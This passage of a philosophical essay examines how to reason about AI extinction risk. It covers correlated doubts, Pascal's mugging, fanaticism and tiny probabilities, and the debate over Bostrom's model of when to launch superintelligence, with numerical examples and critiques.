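Someone who doubts one of these causes has a reason to doubt everything in its row. Lowering the probability of each item separately and then multiplying is a mistake, because it counts a single doubt several times.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI becomes very powerful, and that a catastrophe requires three further steps. If AI becomes very powerful, each step has a 60 percent chance, or 21.6 percent for all three. If AI stays weaker, each step has a 10 percent chance, or 0.1 percent for all three. The total risk is 0.6 × 21.6 percent plus 0.4 × 0.1 percent, or 13 percent. If a sceptic halves the chance of very powerful AI to 30 percent, the total risk also roughly halves, to about 6.6 percent.

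If the sceptic works step by step instead, the average chance of each step is 25 percent (0.3 × 60 percent plus 0.7 × 10 percent), and multiplying the three steps gives 1.6 percent. The estimate has fallen eightfold because the sceptic applied a single twofold doubt to every step and wrongly treated the steps as independent. An argument that can withstand a threefold reduction would survive the first calculation but fail this one.

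The better procedure is to name the shared cause and describe two or three ways it could turn out. For each version, one estimates the probability of each step, how well the remedy would work, and what would be lost by using it. The losses also depend on the version, because very powerful AI would bring larger benefits, which a delay would postpone. One then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its version. A reader who doubts the cause changes only those probabilities. This is the same arithmetic as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments and Herrington's tree, applied to whichever uncertainty affects the most steps.

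A reader who thinks that AI will stay fairly weak and that governments will handle it well can lower the risk estimate for both reasons if neither depends on the other. To check, the reader can imagine learning that AI will become powerful and ask whether they would still expect governments to handle it well. Someone who trusts governments only because weak AI would give them decades to act should lower the estimate only once, since their second reason depends on the first.

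Causes can also work against each other. Heninger mentions that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, seems to think an early arrival of AGI makes a very sudden leap in its abilities less likely. If a disaster needs both, and each has a 50 percent chance, multiplying gives a 25 percent chance of both. But if an early arrival lowers the chance of a sudden leap to 30 percent, the correct figure is 15 percent, so assuming independence overstates the danger.

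## When the chance of making a difference is tiny

Price answered the worry about Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, argued in 2026 that Price's answer concerns the wrong probability.

In a Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If you think the stranger has a one in a quadrillion chance of keeping the promise, and the reward is ten quadrillion days of happy life, the expected gain is ten happy days, which is probably worth more than the wallet. If you think the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise a larger reward.

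Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A man in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin. When you call this a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50 percent. His reply gives you no reason to hand over the wallet, because paying him would have practically no effect on that chance. In the same way, a p(doom) of 10 percent doesn't show that a donation to AI safety is a sensible bet.

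Thornley nonetheless thinks that a person's chance of making a difference is large enough, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. Thornley doesn't estimate the chance, but a comparison with charitable giving shows how large it needs to be. Someone who gives $1 million to the best charities over a career saves about 200 lives, at $5,000 per life. With eight billion lives at stake, a career in AI safety does as much good if it has a one in 40 million chance of preventing extinction.

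Being four acquaintances away from a president or chief executive may or may not be close enough. If each of the four links has a one in 100 chance of passing on the right influence, the chance that all four do is one in 100 million, which is too low. If each link has a one in 50 chance, the combined chance is about one in six million, more than six times what is needed. That leader must then do something that decides the outcome, which lowers the chance further.

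### Actions that may raise the risk

One reader objected that the man in the alley either helps or does nothing, whereas some work on AI safety may increase the danger. Thornley agreed that the chance of causing doom belongs in the calculation. The inequality then becomes

(p × r − h) × V > C

where h is the chance that the action causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

An argument with a large margin can fail under a small discount if the discount applies only to the benefit. Suppose a project costs $10 million, which could save 2,000 lives if given to charities. The project has 3 chances in 100,000 of preventing extinction and 1 in 100,000 of causing it. The net effect is 2 in 100,000, or 160,000 expected lives, which is 80 times what the charities would save. But if the chance of preventing extinction is exaggerated threefold and the chance of causing it is accurate,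 the net effect is zero. If the exaggeration is fourfold, the project causes a net loss of 20,000 lives on average.

The case for acting survives discounting the benefit by a factor of up to pr/(h + C/V), which here is just under three. A larger V barely raises this limit, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. If trillions of future people are at stake, C/V is practically zero and the limit is pr/h, which is exactly three. So when an action might backfire, appealing to the size of the future can't help the case survive a much larger discount.

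Someone who thinks AI will be less powerful than the project's supporters expect should lower their estimates of both the benefit and the harm, which makes the net effect smaller but still positive. Doubts about the quality of the research lower only the benefit, so they can make the net effect negative.

A commenter on Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) proposes ignoring an argument based on a tiny chance if it supports the opposite action equally well. For example, a mugger who promises to reward you for paying is no more credible than an unseen one who would reward you for refusing. The commenter also imagines that human-level AI has only one chance in a trillion of arriving in the next 200 years. Safety research today would then be so premature that it might easily speed up AI or commit the field to bad methods instead of helping.

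The test works when the two possibilities balance exactly, but they rarely do. If V is large enough, even a slight imbalance gives a large expected gain or loss. People usually don't know which way the imbalance goes, in which case finding out may be worth more than acting.

### A donor and a government

Suppose that spending $10 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000, the reduction needed to match the best charities. A government could pay for this alone, or two million donors could give $5,000 each. If the donors share the credit equally, each has one chance in eight billion of making the difference.

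The expected benefit per dollar is the same in both cases. But if everybody ignored chances below one in a million, the government would fund the programme and all two million donors would refuse. A rule about small probabilities therefore has to specify whose decision it applies to, and whether it applies to that decision alone or to all similar decisions together.

A government can require companies to act, which no donor can do, but its mistakes also do much more harm. A donor can look for neglected projects, where $5,000 may achieve far more than the same amount spent as part of a $10 billion programme. These differences affect how much good each can do and the chance of harm, and an ordinary calculation can include them without any special rule for small numbers.

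### Bostrom's 10^52 lives

So far the calculations have counted only people alive today, as the main case in Jones's model does. Nick Bostrom's best-known calculation, from 2013, counts everybody who might ever live. As Tarsney (2019) recounts in *Exceeding Expectations*, Bostrom estimated that civilisation could eventually support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, a 1 followed by 52 zeros. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right, and considered a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. In figures:

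- 10^52 lives × 0.01 = 10^50 expected lives
- 10^50 expected lives × 10^−20 = 10^30 expected lives

Bostrom put the result at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. The numbers as quoted multiply to ten billion times that. Both figures lead to the same conclusion, and an argument that isn't affected by an error that large deserves some suspicion.

The expected value of the minute cut in risk is 10^30 times that of saving one life for certain. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002 percent to Kokotajlo's 65 percent, a factor of about three million. Dividing 10^30 by three million still leaves more than 10^23. If Bostrom's V is right and the action can't backfire, no ordinary discount would reverse the comparison.

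The conclusion doesn't depend on anybody's p(doom), which is a strength, but it also means that nothing anyone could learn about AI would overturn it. The same margin supports any other action that might lower the risk by 10^−20, however silly. Nobody can tell at that scale whether an action lowers the risk or raises it, so a person who accepts the calculation still doesn't know what to do. The case also depends almost entirely on V, the least certain number in the inequality, because V outweighs everything else in it.

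In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben shows how easily such reasoning can support either side. If extinction would be an infinite loss, any plausible chance that AI causes it seems to outweigh all of AI's finite benefits. But humanity might also die out because it lacked superintelligent AI when another threat arrived. Leben argues that the two infinite losses cancel, so ordinary benefits such as the end of disease decide the matter in AI's favour.

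The cancellation works only if the losses are infinite, because then a 50 percent chance of losing everything counts as no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance. If V is finite, the larger risk matters more. If building AI carried a 1 percent risk of extinction and never building it carried a 0.9 percent risk, the difference of 0.1 percentage points would outweigh many ordinary benefits.

### Accepting fanaticism

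Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than a guaranteed good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends this view, which is called fanaticism. It asks the reader to choose between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. Such computers might allow infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that the donation makes this research succeed might be 1 in 10^100, but donating to the research still has the higher expected value.

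Wilkinson admits that this offends his intuition, but he doesn't trust it. In experiments, people have refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, and have judged an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These are plainly mistakes, and they show that people handle small probabilities badly. But someone who is wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 100 might still be right to ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100.

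His better arguments concern what happens to people who reject fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the first with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving you ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

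Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unwelcome results. A *reckless* theory implies that the whole series of trades is worth making, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A *timid* theory implies that some trade along the way is not worth making, however much the devil adds to the prize. The third result is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

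Timidity has an implausible consequence, although it sounds like common sense. Suppose a timid person prefers a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number at all. We can change the first option in small steps. The first step saves 10,000 lives instead of 1,000 in 99 percent of the cases where the rescue works, and 999 in the rest. The second saves 100,000 in that same 99 percent and 998 in the rest. Each step is surely an improvement. After a thousand steps, the option saves a vast number of lives with a probability of 9.9 percent and nobody otherwise. The timid person judged every step an improvement but must still prefer the original option.

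The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy lives add almost no value. But if distant galaxies already contained enough happy lives to bring the universe near that limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people here from poverty would be almost worthless. Wilkinson similarly objects that, if value has a limit, how well the ancient Egyptians lived can affect which charity deserves a donation today, when it should not.

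Reckless theories have problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every finite good. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, and who weighs theories by expected value, must act recklessly if they give a reckless theory any credence at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that people who care more about duties than consequences still have to decide how to treat a tiny chance of breaking an extremely weighty moral rule.

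### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the simplest response, which is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. One of his reasons is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well on average over a long series of independent gambles, but a person who takes a one-in-a-million chance a thousand times in a lifetime has only about a 0.1 percent chance of ever winning.

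Wilkinson replies that this is a reason for caution about one's own life, but not about the good of the world, because a great many people make such choices. If eight billion people each took one such chance, about 8,000 would win. This is a good answer for gambles that succeed or fail separately, but a weaker one for extinction. Everybody who works on AI safety is trying to influence the same event, which can happen only once, so the results can't average out over many cases.

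The threshold also causes trouble because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the devil offers an even chance of ten more years of happy life. That chance is far above any threshold. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, and a rule that ignored every one of them would make the offer worthless. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the whole range of results, except to break ties, but they think even this rule is implausibly timid.

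According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for helping distant generations. One difficulty with ignoring them is that many small chances can add up to a large one. Suppose ten million people can each fire a cheap rocket at an approaching asteroid, with one chance in two million of deflecting it. If everybody fires, the chance that at least one rocket succeeds is over 99 percent. If everybody ignores chances below one in a million, nobody fires and everybody dies.

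### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to keep expected value for ordinary choices without accepting it for extreme ones. He starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anybody disputes. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so the second dominates.

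Dominance by itself settles very little. Compared with doing nothing, a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death has a better chance of saving two lives but a worse chance of avoiding any loss, so neither option dominates. Tarsney points out that anyone who cares about the total amount of good in the world is deeply uncertain about how much there is already, and that this uncertainty can settle the choice.

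If the world's total is measured in lives, the gamble lifts it to at least 1,000 when it wins and the world contained 998 or 999. It pulls the total below 1,000 when it loses and the world contained exactly 1,000. If those three starting totals are about equally likely, the gamble is twice as likely to lift the total to at least 1,000 as to pull it below. The same is true at every other level, so the gamble now dominates doing nothing.

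This works much less well for long shots. In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95 percent sure that the background total lies within a range of 1,000 lives. The gamble still has a 50 percent chance of causing one death.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success at which expected value favours it | Chance at which it dominates doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
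| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

For the ordinary gamble, the two standards nearly agree. For the long shot, dominance requires a probability twelve times as high.

Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a tiny chance of saving the whole future. Saving the one life helps the world reach a given total only if it would otherwise fall just short. If their uncertainty about the total spans about a billion lives, the chance of that is at most around one in a billion. The long shot helps however far short the world would fall, but only if it succeeds. If its chance of success is well below one in a billion, saving the one life gives a better chance of reaching some totals, whether the prize is 10^16 lives or 10^52. Rationality then permits either choice.

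By this standard, a donor with one chance in eight billion may choose the malaria charity. But Tarsney treats a range of a billion lives as a cautious minimum, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings it contains. With a range of a trillion lives, the threshold falls to about one in a trillion, and the donor would have to choose the long shot if enough future lives were at stake. The donor's decision thus depends on how uncertain they are about distant galaxies. This is uncomfortable, because a similar dependence makes timid theories look strange. Tarsney accepts that his theory may require some gambles that seem Pascalian, but he thinks the principle of dominance is much better supported than intuitions about such cases.

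### Discounts that grow with the claim

These theories all take the probabilities as given, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, questioned the estimates. A commenter on Lewis's essay summarises Karnofsky's argument as a case for discounting poorly supported estimates roughly in proportion to the size of the estimated benefit.

The reasoning is Bayesian, which means that it combines a new estimate with what one already had reason to expect. Suppose most projects achieve something close to 0 on some scale, with a typical spread of 1. A new project's supporters claim that it will achieve X, and their estimate has a typical error of s. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is

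X / (1 + s²)

If the error is always 1, this halves every claim. But claims about enormous effects usually rest on guesses, so the error tends to be larger for larger claims.

| Claimed effect | Adjusted, if the typical error is 1 | Adjusted, if the typical error equals the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

In the last column, multiplying the claim by ten divides the adjusted value by about ten. This happens because the margin grows in proportion to the claim, while the proper discount grows with the square of the claim. A bigger promise therefore makes a project, or a mugger's offer, less attractive.

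The size of the effect depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes a project that achieves 1,000 practically impossible from the start. Real projects vary more than a bell curve allows. The best charities save a life for about 1/2,000 of what the American government is willing to pay to save one. If one expects a few projects to be thousands of times better than the rest, the discount should still grow with the claim, but much more slowly. It should also be small when the evidence is good. An astronomer who calculates a very small chance from thousands of observed asteroids has a smaller error than someone who multiplies five guesses, because if each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

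Another commenter on the same essay describes how this goes wrong in debates. One speaker gives an outcome a 1 percent chance. An opponent takes two minutes to argue the figure down to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent, and has five more equally good arguments but no time to present them. The first speaker replies that even 0.01 percent is enough. But five more tenfold cuts would leave one in a billion, and a listener who can foresee those cuts shouldn't accept the figure reached when time ran out.

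### How long the future has to stay safe

Bostrom also gave a more cautious figure, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million of those lives. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated, partly because of how they treat risk that accumulates over time.

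A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even an even chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of extinction below about one in 14 million in every century. People who make this argument often think that the present century's risk is at least 1 percent. By the reasoning of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, a risk that stayed that high would leave little future to save. With a billion people in each century, the value of Bostrom's small cut in risk falls accordingly:

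| Risk of extinction in every later century | Expected future lives | Value of lowering today's risk by a millionth of a point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 billion | 50 lives |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 0.01% | 10 trillion | 100,000 lives |
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 100 million lives |

At 1 percent, the future contains only about a dozen times as many people as are alive today, and ordinary discounts matter again.

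Even a small chance that the danger is temporary weakens this objection. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to almost zero, the expected number of future lives is still about 10^14, and the small cut in risk is worth a million of them. Thorstad's objection therefore has full force only for someone nearly certain that the danger will continue. But this reply multiplies a small probability of lasting safety by an enormous number of future lives, which is the kind of reasoning that a critic of Bostrom's calculation distrusts.

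### One in a million

Lewis argues that people start worrying about Pascal's mugging at probabilities that are far too high. In his view, if a risk is ten times smaller, working on it is ten times less valuable, but that is no reason to dismiss the work. He therefore rejects the claim that working on AI risk would be like accepting Pascal's wager if the risk were only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. He suggests that ordinary reasoning applies at least down to 1 in a million, because people already act on such chances without seeming foolish.

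Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and these failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off, though one pilot who skipped the training would probably never cause a death. Lewis estimates that looking both ways before crossing a road in Britain prevents an injury roughly 8 times in a million. A voter's chance of deciding a close election is between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters, which in a large country is well below one in a million. Many people still think voting is worthwhile because the result affects everybody.

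Lewis's remaining example is asteroid defence. He puts the chance of a collision that would end civilisation at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Thornley's point applies here because this is a baseline risk. A decade of work could lower it by at most one in ten million, which is below Lewis's line. (Chevalier's estimate for American asteroid defence was over a hundred times higher, at about 1 in 80,000.) Lewis claims only that chances above the line are not absurd, without claiming that smaller ones are. He would also accept small acts if some reasonable way of grouping them gave a combined chance of at least one in a million.

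Kokotajlo (2018) also argues, in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, that it is hard to find a principle that rules out the main projects for protecting the long-term future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

We can sort the main arguments about AI by Lewis's line. Most of the chances below are assumed in an argument or required for it to work, and nobody has measured them.

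| Action | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe | Above one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| $10 billion for AI safety, to match the best charities | 1 in 4,000 | Yes |
| $100 billion for AI safety, to pay for itself in Jones's terms | 3 in 100,000 | Yes |
| A career in AI safety, to match $1 million in donations | 1 in 40 million | With 40 such careers |
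| A $5,000 donation, to match the best charities | 1 in 8 billion | With 8,000 such donations |
| Bostrom's minute cut in risk | 1 in 10^20 | No |

Forty people devoting their careers or 8,000 people donating is a realistic group, about the size of a research institute or its supporters, so these arguments are similar to those for voting and flight safety. They may still fail because the work achieves less than its supporters hope or does harm. People would have to repeat Bostrom's reduction in risk 10^14 times, more than 12,000 times for every person alive, for the total to reach one in a million.

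The table omits Bengio's one percent because it is a baseline risk. The research effort he wants would be above the line if it removed even a ten-thousandth of that risk.

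## The same form used for AI's benefits

Bostrom's calculation with 10^52 future lives made almost any reduction in extinction risk seem worthwhile. In February 2026 he published a working paper that leaves out those lives and comes close to the opposite conclusion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines when people now alive should want superintelligence to be launched, if they care only about how long and how well they live. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great change in medicine everyone now alive will die too.

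### Forty years or fourteen hundred

The simplest model in the paper allows two choices, launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everybody's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everybody dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

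(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any x below 97.1 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Doubling the quality of later life raises the threshold only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent, because the extra years alone already bring it close to 100 percent. If success added just 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33.3 percent, and doubling the quality would raise it to 66.7 percent.

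A reader can therefore think that superintelligence is more likely than not to kill everybody and still find that launching it raises life expectancy. This argument concedes only the danger to the pessimists. The threshold is so high because of the 1,400 years of life, which nobody has any experience of, just as nobody has experience of the danger.

### Doubting the cure

Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10 percent chance of giving people the 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with the 40 they had. Survivors can then expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the threshold falls to 1 − 40/176, or about 77 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, they can expect 53.6 years, and the threshold is about 25 percent.

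The argument therefore holds even with considerable doubt about medicine. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, launching is better than never launching as long as the chance of the long life is above about 0.33 percent, which is about 300 times lower than certainty.

That margin depends on giving a year of life in the 35th century the same weight as next year. Bostrom also works with time discounting, and his medium rate is 3 percent a year. At that rate the long life is worth about 33 years and the ordinary one about 18, so the prize shrinks from 35 times what people already have to less than twice. The same formula then gives these thresholds:

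| Chance that a successful launch brings 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking, all years equal | Highest risk worth taking, 3% time discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 10% | 77.3% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 25.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.08% |

Time discounting alone leaves a threshold of 44 percent, and a hundredfold discount for doubt about the cure alone leaves one of 25 percent. Either threshold would still permit a launch at the risks most AI researchers report. Together, the two discounts bring the threshold below one percent, which would rule out a launch at Bengio's figure.

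A believer can push the threshold back up by claiming that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer. If it were certain to be both long and twice as good, the threshold at 3 percent time discounting would be 72 percent. But that is another claim about the benefits, which a reader may also discount.

### Doubting that AI will be powerful

Many sceptics think AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology, unable to kill everybody or to cure ageing. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that they are wrong, and that if they are right, people have 40 years left whether or not anyone launches. Launching then makes a difference only if AI is powerful, and in that case the choice is exactly the one Bostrom described, so the threshold is still 97.1 percent. If the risk from powerful AI is 10 percent, launching still has an expected gain of 122 years per person, down from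 1,220.

A discount of this kind is shared, because it shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor. Doubt about the cure alone is one-sided, because it shrinks only the gain. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a reason to expect much of the doubt about AI to be shared. AI seems most dangerous in the same scenarios where it could raise living standards most.

Bostrom's threshold applies to the chance that powerful AI would kill everybody if it were built, while a published p(doom) also depends on how likely it is to be built. Someone who gives powerful AI a 10 percent chance of being built, and has a p(doom) of 5 percent, thinks it would kill everybody half the time if built. The number to compare with the threshold is therefore 50 percent, since the 5 percent is low mainly because this person doesn't expect powerful AI to be built.

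Money spent on safety, by contrast, is gone whether or not AI turns out to be powerful, so the cost doesn't shrink with the danger. If the chance that AI will be powerful is ten times smaller, the ratio of benefit to cost is ten times smaller too. This is why Jones's spending model could reach a budget of zero. Somebody who thinks AI is mostly hype has a reason to refuse the safety budget, but that belief by itself gives them no reason to favour either launching or waiting.

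A pause falls somewhere between the two. Doubt about AI's power reduces the importance of both the cures a pause would delay and the disaster it is meant to prevent. The other harms of a pause stay the same size. Bostrom lists a recession, regulation that slows useful products without making anything safer, and an enforcement apparatus that outlasts its purpose. Doubt about AI's power therefore weakens the case for a pause much more when these other harms are large than when they are small.

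A cure for ageing may also deserve more doubt than the danger does. An AI system might be able to design a lethal virus years before any system could cure ageing, because a cure would take many treatments, long clinical trials and worldwide distribution. Bostrom himself cites trials and distribution when he explains why systems just short of human level probably wouldn't lower death rates quickly. Anyone who expects a long gap should discount the cure more heavily than the danger, and use the lower rows of the table.

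### What a year of waiting buys

Never launching is a poor baseline, because hardly anyone who wants caution now wants it forever. Bostrom agrees that the real choice is when to launch, and most of his paper concerns a richer model in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. In that model, waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

It pays to wait another year as long as the year's fall in risk is greater than the share of people who would die during it, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them. The point at which waiting stops being worthwhile is a risk of

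p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19 percent. A launch at 90 percent risk, which beat never launching, now looks absurd beside a launch some years later.

The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are mostly short. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is eight months, and with a starting risk of 50 percent it is 9.4 years. If safety work halves the risk every year, those delays are 2.6 and 3.9 years. If it removes only 1 percent a year, people should launch at once in both cases, because waiting gains them so little. (At that slow rate, the paper's table gives a delay of 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80 and 95 percent. The formula gives about 31 years for the higher one.)

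Time discounting usually lengthens the best wait because it makes distant centuries worth less but barely changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon. With a 50 percent risk, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years if progress is 1 percent a year, or to never launching if there is no progress.

One assumption makes the model more impatient than it should be. To give people 40 remaining years on average, Bostrom gives everybody the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year out of eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. A constant chance gets the average lifespan right but puts far too many of the deaths in the near future, and those are the deaths that a short delay would cost. Using today's death rate in the same condition gives the last column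 here:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Launch at once only if risk is below: Bostrom's model | With 3% time discounting | With today's death rate and no time discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly a decade. So even for someone who is purely selfish and has complete faith in the cure, the case for an immediate launch is much weaker than it seems from the 97 percent figure. If safety work could halve the risk every year, it would be worth waiting until the risk had fallen to about 1 percent.

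In later versions of the model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety work vary. He expects moderate progress until the dangerous systems exist, rapid progress once researchers can test them directly, and then a long slowdown after the easier problems are solved. The best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying until the systems exist and then pausing for some months or a few years before using them widely.

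The plan works only if somebody can pause at that point. A leading company could pause until its rivals caught up, but Bostrom notes that current leads are a few months. A pause of a year or two would require an agreement among competitors who had just spent years racing each other. Such an agreement may well fail, and if it does, rushing to that point leads to an earlier launch with most of the original risk.

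### Who counts and who decides

The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work, responded with alarm in *Full speed ahead!*. He finds it remarkable that an author who did so much to make philosophers care about distant generations counts only people alive today. Bostrom states openly in his paper that he is leaving future people for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can disown the conclusion as a mere calculation while policymakers take it as advice.

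Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers often make progress by working out one part at a time. He adds that governments care far less about people not yet conceived than about their present citizens. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but quoting the 97 percent as his opinion of how much risk humanity ought to take would misrepresent him.

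Barnett defends the focus on the present more firmly. He thinks people can reliably predict only short-term consequences, so it would be wrong to impose concrete harm on living people for speculative benefits in the far future. But this harm is also partly speculative, since it depends on AI saving the people who would die during a delay.

People who care even a little about later generations could wait much longer to launch AI. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's basic model, selfish people would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32 percent, with a life expectancy of 774 years. One reader of the paper proposed testing the case where people will give up a tenth of that expectancy for later generations. They could then wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would be about 16 percent.

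#### The same average, differently shared

A footnote in the paper allows x to stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills, instead of the chance that it kills everybody. The same reader pointed out that, under this reading, the simple model rates a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each as better than doing nothing, because the average is 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous, yet it is arguably less bad than a 97 percent chance of extinction, since the survivors could have descendants.

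Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant only to show when a launch raises life expectancy, on the assumptions given, not to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. These replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes the main point, that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a policy. The paper concedes this too, stating that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

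Averages also don't show who benefits. If a successful launch gave the treatment to one person in ten, the threshold would be 77 percent, the same as if everyone had a 10 percent chance of getting it. But in the first case, nine in ten people would face the full risk without benefiting.

Bostrom considers some differences between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so they should generally want an earlier date than the young and comfortable. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. Someone who believes that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from further years would favor a later launch, but Bostrom rejects that belief. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year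 for excellent health.

#### Consent

Häggström also objects that the paper leaves out consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a step, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of death in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people often change their minds about strange choices after thinking about them.

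Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that the patient decides whether to have the surgery, and that working out the odds helps the patient choose. Who should choose is a separate question. But the comparison with surgery fails here, because a patient can avoid an operation's risks by refusing it, while a person who refuses superintelligence is exposed to it anyway. A government can't use one person's threshold for accepting a gamble to determine which gambles it may impose on everyone else, and a company has even less basis for doing so.

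### Longer lives in an economist's model

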